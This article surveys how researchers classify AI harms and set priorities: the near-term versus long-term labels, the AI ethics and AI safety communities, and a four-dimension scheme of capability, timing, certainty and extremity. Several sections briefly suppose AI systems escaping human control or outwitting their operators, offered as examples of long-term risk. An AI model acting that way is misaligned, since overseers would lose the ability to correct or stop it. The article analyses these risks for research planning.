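# Classifying AI risks and research priorities: capability, timing, certainty and extremity

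## AI harms, AI risks and the labels "near-term" and "long-term"

Researchers who study the harms of artificial intelligence (AI) often label their concerns "near-term" or "long-term". Near-term concerns are usually problems that existing systems already cause, such as biased decisions, loss of privacy and accidents with self-driving cars. Long-term concerns are usually problems that researchers expect from much more capable systems, up to the loss of human control over machines and human extinction. A second pair of labels, "AI ethics" and "AI safety", refers to the two research communities that grew up around these concerns. People use both pairs to describe a field of study and to argue about which parts of it deserve attention.

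### Harm, risk and research priority

A harm is a setback to people, groups or institutions that has happened or could happen. One example is the extra time someone spends in prison because of biased software. Some courts in the United States consult software that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, draws on an article by the AI researcher Kate Crawford to describe racial bias in such software, which led to harsher prison sentences for African-Americans than for Americans of European descent.

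A risk is a possible harm, considered together with how likely it is and how large it would be. Suppose another state plans to buy similar software. Nobody there has been harmed yet, but an official can assess the risk by asking how likely the scores are to be skewed and how much extra prison time would follow.

A research priority is a judgement that a problem deserves more effort now than others do. Even a complete list of harms and risks does not establish which problems are priorities. Someone can accept that skewed scoring does harm and will probably happen again, and still want research money to go elsewhere, perhaps because the remedy is known and only a law requiring it is missing.

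The usual first step in ranking hazards is to compare their expected losses, which are the probability of each hazard multiplied by the size of the loss if it happens. A hypothetical hazard with a 90 per cent chance of injuring 1,000 people has an expected loss of 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 injuries. Another with a one-in-1,000 chance of injuring a million people equally badly has an expected loss of 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 injuries. The rarer hazard ranks slightly higher, although it will almost certainly never happen. If its true probability is one in 2,000, its expected loss falls to 500 injuries and the order reverses, but hardly anyone can tell those two probabilities apart for an event without precedent.

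Even a correct figure would not be enough to decide where to put research effort, because research may prevent more of one loss than of the other. If a year of research could prevent half of the first loss but only a hundredth of the second, it would spare 450 people from the first hazard or 10 from the second. Counting people also works only because both hazards cause the same kind of injury. To compare a lost job with a longer prison sentence, someone first has to decide how bad each is.

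Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, use an informal version of this reasoning. They compare research on very advanced AI to home insurance, where a modest premium makes sense as long as the chance of a fire is not negligible, even if it is low. The comparison supports some spending but doesn't settle how much. Baum describes a bolder version among people who give great weight to the far future. They think any nonzero probability that a future AI could take over the world is enough to warrant attention. That test is much easier to pass, since almost any imaginable catastrophe has a probability above zero.

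### AI ethics and AI safety

AI ethics is the research community centred on fairness, accountability and harms from deployed systems. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Häggström (2024) lists bias, deepfakes and other misinformation, intellectual property, privacy, and AI's energy use among the community's typical subjects. Some of these concerns predate the current wave of AI. White House staff raised questions of fairness and accountability in a 2014 report on "big data". In July 2016 the first AI Now symposium gathered 100 experts in New York to discuss inequality, labour, ethics and healthcare, according to the AI Now Institute, a research centre that grew out of the event. Since 2018 the community has held an annual meeting, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency.

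AI safety is the research community that works mainly to prevent dangerous behaviour and loss of control, especially in advanced AI systems. Much of its work concerns existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Two of its terms recur throughout the debate. "Superintelligence" refers to a hypothetical machine smarter than humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and "alignment" refers to the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals people want it to pursue.

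The worry behind AI safety goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent" machine could improve itself and leave human intelligence far behind. This worry reached a wide readership only in 2014, with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Safety researchers work mainly in AI companies, non-profit organisations and a few university institutes, and they meet at workshops attached to the large machine-learning conferences.

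Häggström says the fields differ mostly in emphasis, and that both now study large language models, the systems behind chatbots. An outsider could easily miss the division. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson took leave from the University of Texas in 2022 to work on safety at OpenAI. Only months earlier, he had thought the two fields' names meant more or less the same thing. Häggström recounts that Aaronson then learned that the communities "despise each other".

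### How the labels became standard

Researchers discussed the long term before they began to argue over it. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence convened a panel on "Long-Term AI Futures" in 2008. The agenda by Russell and colleagues, first published in *AI Magazine* in 2015, has one part on "short-term" research priorities and another on "long-term" ones. The short-term part covers unemployment, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy, and ways to prove that software behaves as its designers specified. The long-term part concerns systems that would surpass people at most cognitive tasks, and it also begins with proof. The two headings therefore divide a single programme of work. More than 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting the agenda.

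By 2016 people were using the same words to distinguish opposing sides. Baum gives two reasons for the change. The first is that advances in deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, had put AI into everyday products and made bold predictions sound more plausible. The second is that Bostrom's book and public warnings from celebrities had brought sudden, serious attention to superintelligence, which provoked a backlash. Crawford called the warnings "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today" in *The New York Times*. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, had already compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Another researcher, Oren Etzioni, suggested that AI more than 25 years away did not merit attention. Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that it could merit attention.

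The United States government leaned slightly toward the near-term side of this argument. The AI Now symposium was part of a White House initiative, and its full title ended with "in the Near Term". In *Is This Time Different?*, a talk at the symposium, President Obama's economic adviser Furman (2016) discussed whether AI would affect jobs differently from earlier machines. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, heard many speakers at the initiative's other events put short-term concerns ahead of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as a person across all cognitive tasks.

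That October, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", because the government should do almost the same things in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified: deal with present problems of security, privacy and safety, and invest in research on longer-term ones. The report also considered it very unlikely that machines would match human intelligence across the board within 20 years. This forecast helps explain why the label "long-term" seemed to fit. While most experts expected advanced AI to be decades away, it rarely mattered whether the label referred to a kind of machine or to a date.

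In the same month, Baum (2016) described two groups of experts in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. One wanted action against superintelligence now, even if it was centuries away, because of the scale of the possible catastrophe. The other considered the fear premature and preferred to work on existing and near-future AI. Baum thought people could address both problems at once.

In 2017 Miles Brundage, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, wrote *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* for people considering careers in the field. He defined short-term policy as dealing with "issues society is grappling with today", such as liability for driverless cars, algorithmic bias and automated surveillance. Long-term policy deals with issues that will not arise, or will be much smaller, until AI is "much more advanced than it is today". He thus defined short-term issues by timing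 but long-term issues by capability. Brundage estimated that less than 10 per cent of work on AI policy concerned highly capable future systems, and his nearly complete list of places for such research had only eight entries. He also warned that the distinction was "not very solid", since advanced AI might arrive sooner than many expected.

In a 2018 paper, Baum called the two camps "presentists", who hold that attention should go to existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who want it to go to the potential for radically transformative long-term AI. These groups are not the same as AI ethics and AI safety. Many of Baum's presentists are engineers who think narrow, testable systems make better science and regard the social effects as someone else's job. Some of the futurists mainly want to build a machine with general intelligence. Baum treated the split as a generalisation, noting that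 some experts accept both claims.

*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, applied the two labels to both issues and the people working on them. It contrasted "immediate or imminent challenges", such as privacy and algorithmic bias, with longer-term concerns "that are less certain", such as AI with broad superhuman capabilities, and linked each set to one of "two seemingly separate communities of researchers". This defined the labels by certainty as well as by date and capability. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh called the supposed disconnect a mistake, much as Baum had urged a reconciliation, so people who wanted to weaken the labels helped make them standard.

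### The dispute in 2023

Until 2023 this was mainly an argument among specialists, with an occasional newspaper column. In March 2023 Elon Musk and others signed an open letter calling for a temporary halt to AI development. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, whose signatories wanted "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes the preamble, in which the organisers acknowledged a broad range of urgent risks but said that people found the most severe ones difficult to raise.

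Two weeks before the Statement, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, responded to Hinton's earlier warnings by urging people to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to attend to today's problems. In June, Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that talk of doomsday served technology companies and weakened the case for regulation.

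The editors added the word "tomorrow"; the Statement contains no date. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, noticed this and objected that some critics wanted to push the question of existential risk aside "or into the distant future". By then many people close to the leading companies no longer thought that future was distant. Häggström observes that as late as 2021, estimates of the time left before AI reaches a critical level of capability ran to decades, but by 2024 they were often less than ten years. He proposes that researchers stop using "long-term" for an event that many experts think could happen within the decade.

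### Dimensions, clusters and categories

If "long-term" can refer to something that may happen soon, the label must depend on more than time. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) suggests that "near-term" and "long-term" name clusters of issues. "Cluster" has a particular meaning here, which is easier to see in an example from outside AI.

Restaurants differ in price and in how long customers wait for food. Each of these is a dimension, a single respect in which things can differ by degree. "Licensed restaurant" is a category, with a rule that decides what belongs in it, since a restaurant either has a licence to sell alcohol or does not. "Fast food" is a cluster, which means that its members tend to share positions on several dimensions, though the definition doesn't require them to. Most places that people call fast food are quick and cheap and sell much the same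 menu in every town, but an airport sandwich bar can be quick and expensive, and a noodle stall can be quick and cheap with a menu found nowhere else.

Prunkl and Whittlestone separate four dimensions that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" combine: how capable the AI is, when its effects are felt, how certain they are and how extreme. Because these features tend to occur together, the labels help people guess what a concern involves, but they cause confusion in arguments. A researcher who dismisses "long-term" concerns about AI may mean that the machines do not exist yet, or that nobody understands the danger well enough to study it, and a reply to one objection does not answer the other.

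## The argument that the two labels mix four dimensions

Prunkl and Whittlestone presented their paper in February 2020 at a conference on AI, ethics and society in New York. They accept that researchers who study the effects of AI have different priorities, and that a growing field needs some way to divide up its work, such as by sector (medicine or the military) or by discipline (law or computer science). But they argue that people had come to rely too heavily on the labels "near-term" and "long-term", which describe the differences in priorities badly.

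According to this argument, authors define "near-term" and "long-term" by different features, and some use one feature for the first label and another for the second. The labels therefore refer to clusters of issues, not positions on a single scale. Researchers who emphasize these two clusters too much lose information and misunderstand each other. On this view, they should instead describe their priorities on four graded scales: capability, timing, certainty and extremity.

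### What the definitions measure

The evidence for the first step is a table of quotations from five works, sorted by dimension. The capability row contains Baum's contrast between "existing and near-term AI" and "radically transformative long-term AI", and Brundage's definition of long-term issues as those that arise when AI is much more advanced. The timing row contains Brundage's definition of short-term issues as those society is grappling with today. It also has similar phrases from the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna and from the legal scholar Edward Parson and colleagues, who mention AI applications that already exist or that people expect very soon.

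On the long-term side of the timing row is a phrase from Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh about concerns that are "less certain". The same phrase appears again in the certainty row, opposite their description of immediate challenges with "fairly clear players and parameters". The extremity row has only one entry, a reference by Parson and colleagues to "the existential risks of extreme AI advances". Its near-term cell is empty. Sorting the same entries by author makes the inconsistency easier to see:

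| Work quoted | Dimension used for "near-term" | Dimension used for "long-term" |
|---|---|---|
| Baum | Capability | Capability |
| Brundage | Timing | Capability |
| Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh | Certainty | Certainty and timing |
| Parson and colleagues | Timing | Extremity |
| Krakovna | Timing | No quotation |

Under Brundage's two definitions, an issue can be both short-term and long-term, or neither. Automated surveillance is one of his short-term issues because society already faces it. It may also become a much larger problem once AI is more advanced, which would make it a long-term issue too. A problem that modest AI systems will first cause in ten years fits neither definition.

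Filling in the table takes some judgement. Prunkl and Whittlestone put the phrase from Parson and colleagues under timing, but elsewhere they cite the same work as an example of defining "near-term" by capability. Either reading is reasonable, since an application that exists today uses today's technology. Five works are enough to establish that usage varies, but not how often authors define the two labels by different dimensions.

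The empty cell means that none of the quoted authors defined near-term issues by how extreme they are. Prunkl and Whittlestone's description of extremity as a choice between studying harms of every size and prioritizing the largest helps explain this. A researcher who doesn't prioritize the largest harms has not thereby chosen to study only small ones, and some people who work on existing systems think today's problems are as serious as anything AI might cause later. Long-term risks can therefore be extreme without near-term harms being mild.

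Baum did fill the cell a few months later in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2020), writing that near-term AI "arguably" has the mildest effects. He assumed that AI will become more capable and that people will use it in more consequential settings. He added that someone who gives moral weight only to people alive now could reach the opposite ranking.

### What two clusters leave out

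According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, issues that people call near-term tend to arise now or soon, from existing or foreseeable systems, and their consequences are mostly immediate. Those called long-term tend to arise far in the future, after large advances in AI, and to threaten severe harm with very long-lasting consequences.

These descriptions are accurate enough as generalisations, but they hide people's reasons for choosing a problem. One researcher may study existing systems because she thinks advanced AI is a century away. Her colleague may study the same systems because he thinks people alive today have the strongest claim to help. Good evidence that advanced AI was five years away might change her plans but not his. Someone who knew only that both work on "near-term" issues could not predict that difference. Researchers who prioritise advanced AI also disagree about why it is dangerous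 and what anyone can usefully do about it now.

Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that the two labels may also have led researchers to neglect problems that fall between them. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'* develops this point, describing research on current applications as reactive. Concern about bias and privacy, for example, grew after well-publicised failures such as racial bias in parole software and data breaches in DeepMind's work with the Royal Free Hospital in London. The article also describes the assumptions behind research on human-level AI as too broad to guide decisions today. It recommends looking 5 to 15 years ahead, at effects that researchers can already anticipate from current trends but that society can still change.

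Researchers do seem to have neglected medium-term AI. In 2020 Baum knew of only two earlier publications that treated it as a subject in its own right. It is less clear that the labels caused this neglect. Baum reports that one of the two publications attributed it partly to researchers' disciplines and methods. A sociologist who interviews people affected by a scoring system needs a system that exists, while a philosopher can reason about a machine that nobody has built. If methods are the main cause, better labels will not do much to increase research on medium-term AI.

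### Etzioni and Bostrom

Prunkl and Whittlestone cite a 2016 exchange in *MIT Technology Review* as an example of misunderstanding. On 20 September, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, responded to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with an article headed "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

Etzioni relied on a survey, which AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* describes. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence had sent a single question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, who are researchers with long records of significant work in the field. The question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought "we will achieve" it. Eighty fellows replied:

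| Answer | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Within a decade | 0% |
| Between 10 and 25 years from now | 7.5% |
| Later than that | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni counted anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. Since 92.5 per cent of the replies fell into the last two groups, he concluded that few experts saw a threat.

Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, objected that the survey asked only when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Someone can believe that superintelligence is 40 years away and still think it is dangerous. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey. Bostrom's book did not claim that a breakthrough was near, and he thought the experts in his own surveys gave too little weight to late dates. One of those surveys, of the 100 most cited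 AI researchers, did ask about consequences. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level machines would turn out badly or catastrophically for humanity.

The two sides' surveys differed little on dates. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre where Bostrom worked and with which Dafoe was affiliated, described the results as similar. Dafoe and Russell's argument was not new either. Two advocates of safety research had written in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) that they expected human-level machines later than AI scientists tended to. They wanted research to begin anyway because they thought making such machines safe would probably take several decades.

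Etzioni's response appeared beneath the reply. He apologised for quoting an anonymous researcher who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He wrote that "time will tell" on the remaining differences, but he did not address whether a distant danger could deserve attention now.

Prunkl and Whittlestone conclude that the real disagreement between Etzioni and Bostrom was about how important it was to work on superintelligence in 2016 and how much progress that work could make. This seems right about the survey, which could not have settled either question.

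The arrival date still affects how urgent the research is. Suppose that making superintelligence safe will take 30 years of research. If the machine arrives in 40 years, the research has to begin within a decade. If it arrives in 200 years, the research can wait for more than a century. The survey put both possibilities in the same group, "more than 25 years". To find out whether the work was urgent, the two sides would have had to compare the time available with the time needed, and the survey covered only the time available.

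Etzioni may also have emphasised timing in 2016 because he expected reliable warning signs before advanced AI arrived, which would make it reasonable to put off the work until they appeared. The exchange is therefore weak evidence that the labels themselves misled him. In 2020 he published a list of such signs, which he compared to canaries in a coal mine. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives his examples, which include fully self-driving cars and AI systems that work as doctors. His case is also slightly unusual. According to Baum, people who favour near-term work usually appeal to feasibility, certainty or urgency, and definitions based on dates are less common.

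### Readings of "term" and motives for research

Prunkl and Whittlestone treat capability and timing as two readings of the word "term", because both involve a point in time. A "long-term" issue may come from machines that engineers will build much later, or it may have effects that people will feel much later. Software in use today can cause the second kind, for instance by making an existing inequality permanent. To separate the two readings, Prunkl and Whittlestone plot issues on a chart with capability on one axis and timing on the other.

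Certainty and extremity don't refer to time, so Prunkl and Whittlestone class them as motives for choosing one problem over another. The Open Philanthropy Project, a funder, appealed to extremity in 2016 when it said that, other things being equal, it was more interested in developments that would affect more people more deeply. Andrew Ng appealed to certainty in his remark about overpopulation on Mars, because he doubted that anyone could work productively on a problem so far from present experience. The best-understood problems are often not the ones with the most extreme possible consequences, and Prunkl and Whittlestone think this tension may be a central cause of the division between the communities.

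Separating readings from motives helps because disagreements about each need different responses. A definition is enough when two people use "long-term" in different senses, but people who want different things from research can agree on every definition and still disagree about what to study.

The two are less distinct than the scheme suggests. Timing can also be a motive for someone who wants to help people alive today. A level of capability isn't tied to a particular date, so "advanced AI" means "AI in the distant future" only to someone who expects slow progress.

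### The recommendations

The paper ends with three requests to researchers. Anyone who uses "near-term" or "long-term" should specify what the label refers to and, above all, distinguish current from advanced systems and immediate from distant effects. Both distinctions are matters of degree. For example, a group that says it studies "near-term risks" might instead say it studies how hiring software already in use will affect the earnings of ethnic minorities over the next 20 years.

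Researchers should also state the assumptions behind their priorities. Prunkl and Whittlestone praise Dafoe's 2018 research agenda for its explicit focus on extreme risks, although they would have liked more of the reasoning behind it. They also praise Parson and colleagues for explaining that they chose the intermediate range because it suited their expertise and received relatively little attention.

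Finally, Prunkl and Whittlestone ask researchers to try to understand why others have chosen differently, with help from conferences, workshops and journals that make room for such debates. They hope these habits will reduce hostility, make research agendas more coherent and draw attention to neglected subjects.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020) praised the paper for giving researchers "concrete language and tools" for discussing each other's work. It also called the divide between the communities artificial. This goes further than Prunkl and Whittlestone, who think the differences in priorities are real but the labels describe them poorly.

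Prunkl and Whittlestone list "race dynamics" among long-term issues, but the summary mistakenly changes this to "race relations". AI safety researchers use "race dynamics" to mean competition between companies or countries to build advanced AI first. Readers from different communities can evidently misread each other's vocabulary, and stating a position on the four dimensions would not have prevented this small mistake.

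### Whether a loose label does harm

One could argue that "near-term" and "long-term" don't need precise definitions, since people say "fast food" every day without defining it and the vagueness rarely matters. Prunkl and Whittlestone grant that such divisions can be useful and object mainly to the prominence of this one.

Baum's 2020 paper mixes dimensions, but it is unlikely to mislead readers because Baum warns them that near-term and long-term AI, as he defines them, can overlap in time. He defines near-term AI by feasibility, as AI that already exists or has a clear path to being built, and long-term AI by capability, as AI with at least human-level general intelligence. The United States Air Force, for example, plans to fly the B-52H bomber, which dates from the 1960s, into the 2050s. If engineers installed today's AI in the aircraft and left it there, that near-term AI would be in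 use for decades. Human-level AI might arrive within 25 years and would still count as long-term.

Problems arise when nobody gives the warning and someone infers one feature of the cluster from another. An official might hear that a risk is "long-term", meaning that it comes from advanced AI, and decide that it can wait. This inference was usually right about timing when advanced AI seemed decades away, but it could be a serious mistake now that many experts expect such systems much sooner. Prunkl and Whittlestone's case is therefore stronger now than it was in 2020, although their paper's only detailed example of the confusion is the exchange over superintelligence.

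The labels can also imply judgements unrelated to classification. "Near-term" may suggest that biased software is a passing problem or that the people who study it are short-sighted, while "long-term" can make the other side sound far-sighted. These associations remain even when readers know which issues belong to each cluster.

### Whether there are four dimensions

Before settling on four dimensions, Prunkl and Whittlestone list five features that the labels mix. They list when an issue arises and how long its consequences last as separate features, but combine them under "impacts" in the final scheme. This obscures the difference between issues that begin at the same time but last for different periods. For example, a faulty medical tool that a hospital withdraws after a month and a biased dataset that companies reuse for 30 years may both start causing harm this year, but the harm from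 the dataset could last much longer.

Baum, who cites Prunkl and Whittlestone's paper, uses six dimensions: chronology, feasibility, certainty, capability, impacts and urgency. Some of these names match Prunkl and Whittlestone's but have different meanings. Baum uses "impacts" for how large the effects are, which Prunkl and Whittlestone call "extremity", while they use "impacts" for when the effects occur. Baum's "certainty" is about whether anyone can build the AI in question, while theirs is about how well people understand its effects.

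Baum thinks there may be "no one correct choice of dimensions", because different purposes call for different ones. The four dimensions are better seen as a choice made for a purpose than as a discovery about AI. An extra dimension is worth having if it separates positions that people confuse in practice. By that test, there is a good case for separating when a harm begins from how long it lasts. The case for adding urgency is weaker, since one can usually work it out from the problem's size, the time left and the time a remedy would take.

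Even a well-chosen dimension needs units. A lawyer who calls a harm "long-lasting" may be thinking of 30 years, while a philosopher concerned with human extinction may be thinking of millions. If both place their concern towards the long-lasting end of the scale without specifying a number of years, they are using one term for different things, as people did with the original two labels.

### Disagreements that the dimensions do not record

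Prunkl and Whittlestone discuss moral disagreements separately from the four dimensions. Someone who believes that society should first help its worst-off members, for example, will probably work on global fairness or social justice whatever she thinks about certainty and extremity. Two researchers can therefore place a problem at the same point on all four dimensions and still disagree about whether it should come first. The scheme was meant to describe priorities, and choosing between them also requires moral premises.

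The four dimensions also leave out why people build AI. In 2018, Baum proposed replacing the division between presentists and futurists with one between people who develop AI for intellectual reasons and people who develop it to benefit society. Two engineers with these different motives may work on the same system, with the same effects, and so share a position on all four dimensions.

The argument also omits suspicion between the communities. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, distinguish the evaluation of particular risks from "the politics of risk". The *Nature* editorial of June 2023 made a political argument when it said that talk of doomsday served technology companies. Such talk could serve the companies even if the danger were real, so a better estimate of the danger would not rebut this argument.

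In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas accept that the communities differ in their beliefs, their values and the methods they think will work. But they propose an "incompletely theorized agreement", which is almost the opposite of full disclosure. The term comes from legal theory and describes an arrangement in which people support the same measure without agreeing on the reasons for it. An AI ethics researcher might want independent testing of new models to find bias, and an AI safety researcher might want it to find dangerous capabilities. Both can support a law requiring such tests, and a debate about their deepest assumptions might only drive them apart.

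This is probably the better advice for a coalition that wants to pass a law. It is less useful to a foundation that has applications from both researchers but can fund only one, because the foundation needs to know what each assumes. The coalition may face the same difficulty later, when the new testing body has to decide how much of its budget to spend on looking for bias.

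## Capability and timing: how advanced the AI is and when the harm comes

The labels "near-term" and "long-term" combine how advanced an AI is with when its harm comes, but these are separate dimensions. A concern can involve less advanced AI and harm in the distant future, or the reverse. A foundation choosing between two grant applications therefore needs to know both what kind of AI each applicant is worried about and when they expect the harm.

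### What capability measures

Capability is how advanced an AI system must be for a given concern to arise. Skewed sentencing scores are at the low end because they require only simple statistics. A machine that nobody could switch off is near the high end because it would have to repeatedly outwit the people running it. Fake online personas that can hold a convincing conversation are in between, since they became practical only with large language models.

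Some concerns shrink as AI improves, so it is more informative to give the range of capability over which a concern holds than only the level at which it starts. For example, critics of autonomous weapons, which select and fire at targets without a human decision, worry that the weapons cannot tell soldiers from civilians. In *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, Baum wrote that the AI of 2020 could not do this adequately but that later systems might. Better AI would then weaken this objection, although it would probably also lead armies to buy more of the weapons.

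"Advanced" also covers many abilities that do not develop together. Häggström observes that he and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, are each smarter than the other in some respects. More recent systems are uneven too. In 2026, AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) points out that it did this without being able to ask powerful questions of its own.

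Different AI risks depend on different abilities. The risk of telephone fraud, for example, depends on how well AI imitates voices. Häggström thinks the ability to do AI research is especially important, because systems that matched people at it could greatly speed up AI progress.

### Four dates

Timing is when a harm begins and how long it lasts. (Some taxonomies of AI harm use the word differently, for whether a harm arises before or after developers release a system.) Planning around a concern requires four dates:

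- when AI reaches the necessary capability
- when the harm begins
- when the harm ends, if it ever does
- the latest date at which preventive work can start and still finish in time

The latest starting date equals the date when the harm begins minus the time the work takes.

Baum's example of the B-52H bomber, which is due to fly into the 2050s, shows how far apart these dates can be. Suppose that in 2028 engineers equip the bomber with target-recognition software that they could have written in 2020. The software works well until 2045, when it starts to mistake a new civilian lorry for a military vehicle. The errors continue until the Air Force retires the aircraft in 2059. If writing and testing a replacement takes six years, the work has to begin by 2039 to prevent these errors.

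In this example the capability arrives 25 years before the harm, which then lasts 14 years. The software needs no breakthrough, so this is a near-term concern by capability but a distant one by timing. The lorry is hypothetical, but armed forces do keep old technology this long. Baum cites a 2016 report that some American nuclear weapon systems still used 8-inch floppy disks from the 1970s.

The timing differs for other risks. An AI system that escaped human control might do harm within days of its arrival, so work on controlling it has to start before the capability exists. Competition between companies can do harm even before advanced AI arrives. If developers cut back on testing to build it first, their rushed products may injure people years before anyone succeeds, and even if no one ever does.

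### The four corners of the chart

Prunkl and Whittlestone plot capability from left to right and timing from bottom to top. Each corner of their chart has its own kind of concern:

| | Current AI | Much more advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Distant or long-lasting effects** | Software that makes an existing inequality permanent; lasting changes in what people regard as private | Loss of human control; a permanent shift of power between countries |
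| **Immediate effects** | A self-driving car accident; a biased parole score | A wave of job losses that ends once people find other work |

The chart can also show where research groups concentrate. Prunkl and Whittlestone put the AI Now Institute in the bottom left corner and Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI across the top. They say that Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence covers a much wider area. They focus their own work on the upper left, mainly because other researchers have paid less attention to that area.

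The two labels most obscure the case where current systems have lasting effects. Suppose a bank's software refuses loans to people from a poor district because earlier borrowers there fell behind on their payments. Residents then cannot start businesses or repair their homes, so the district stays poor. The bank trains its next system on records from those years, and that system refuses loans to the residents' children. A programmer could have corrected the original error in an afternoon, but correcting the software now would not undo the poverty it helped prolong.

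Privacy norms can change in a similar way. A person who grows up with microphones and cameras at home may not object to them at work. In some countries the law protects the privacy that people can reasonably expect, so a change in habits can also weaken their legal rights. This harm has no clear starting date and may never end.

The University of Cambridge article gives two larger examples. Algorithmic bias, unemployment and the growing power of technology companies could together lock in much more extreme global inequality. Language models used to run fake personas could damage the shared information that democracies depend on. Neither requires human-level AI, and some researchers think effects like these could slowly add up to a catastrophe.

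Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that researchers who treat capability and timing as one thing will overlook such questions. This seems likely, because neither "near-term" nor "long-term" describes them well. Researchers in a "near-term" programme might study only the loan software's refusals this year, while those in a "long-term" programme might consider the next century but ignore such simple software.

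The bottom right-hand corner of the table is the hardest to fill. If "immediate" means soon after today, a machine that is decades away cannot have immediate effects, and in 2020 the corner looked almost empty. The job losses in the table belong there only if "immediate" means that the effects start soon after the machine's release and end quickly.

Shorter forecasts cause a different problem. Someone who expects people to lose control of AI in 2028 should put this concern at the bottom of the chart, because the harm begins soon, and also at the top, because it may last forever. A vertical bar from the start of the harm to its end could show both, which a single point cannot. The bomber's software would have a short bar on the left of the chart, starting well above the bottom.

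Prunkl and Whittlestone acknowledge that placing a concern on the chart also requires a forecast. People who disagree about whether advanced AI threatens human survival will put that concern in different places. Prunkl and Whittlestone hope such disputes will be productive, because each side has to commit to a claim the other can question.

### The neglected middle

Most of the chart lies between the corners. Prunkl and Whittlestone give two examples of work there: asking what a sector such as medicine might look like in 5 to 10 years if current trends continue, and studying systems that are more capable than today's but far from superintelligent.

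In Harvard Law School's *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context*, Parson and colleagues describe medium-term AI as AI that might transform societies by changing what people can do, what they know and how they behave, while remaining mostly under human control. Baum considers this definition reasonable but notes that people already use AI on a very large scale, so scale does not clearly separate medium-term AI from present AI. Human-level AI would also not necessarily escape human control. He therefore uses "medium-term" for AI between systems with a clear path to being built and systems with human-level general intelligence.

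Baum proposes a "medium-term AI hypothesis" that an intermediate period matters to both presentists and futurists. Presentists may care about this period because the problems they work on, such as social justice or armed conflict, will continue into it. Futurists may care because engineers will design and build the first human-level systems during it. Baum also considers the possibility that this period is instead a "dead zone", too obscure to interest presentists and too insignificant to interest futurists.

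Baum tests the hypothesis in four areas and finds only partial support. Institutions that govern AI often last for decades, so a government agency created for today's systems may still be in charge when much more advanced ones arrive. Some military and national security organisations already pay attention to long-term AI and will probably remain active throughout. Baum cannot tell whether efforts at collective action will last long enough to matter. He is also unsure about companies, because it is unclear whether they can make money from technologies that lead towards human-level AI.

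Events have since settled much of the question about companies. Patel reports Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led more than 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic also sells Claude to the public, so futurists have good reason to study commercial products, which now help to build their successors. Baum's claim about people is still untested. He inferred what presentists and futurists ought to find important from their values, and left it to others to ask them.

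The University of Cambridge article advises looking 5 to 15 years ahead in response to the "Collingridge dilemma", which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in 1980. A technology's effects are hard to predict before it is well developed, and by the time they are obvious, it is often too late to change them. For example, when a hospital is considering software that decides which patients to treat first, nobody knows how doctors will adapt to it. Ten years later everyone can see how they adapted, but by then the hospital has reorganised its staff and records around the software.

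The article calls effects in this range a possible "sweet spot". To find them, researchers need both technical experts, who know what AI may soon be able to do, and the many kinds of people it will affect. It says that existing methods for studying the future favour either deep expertise or wide participation, and that none combines the two well.

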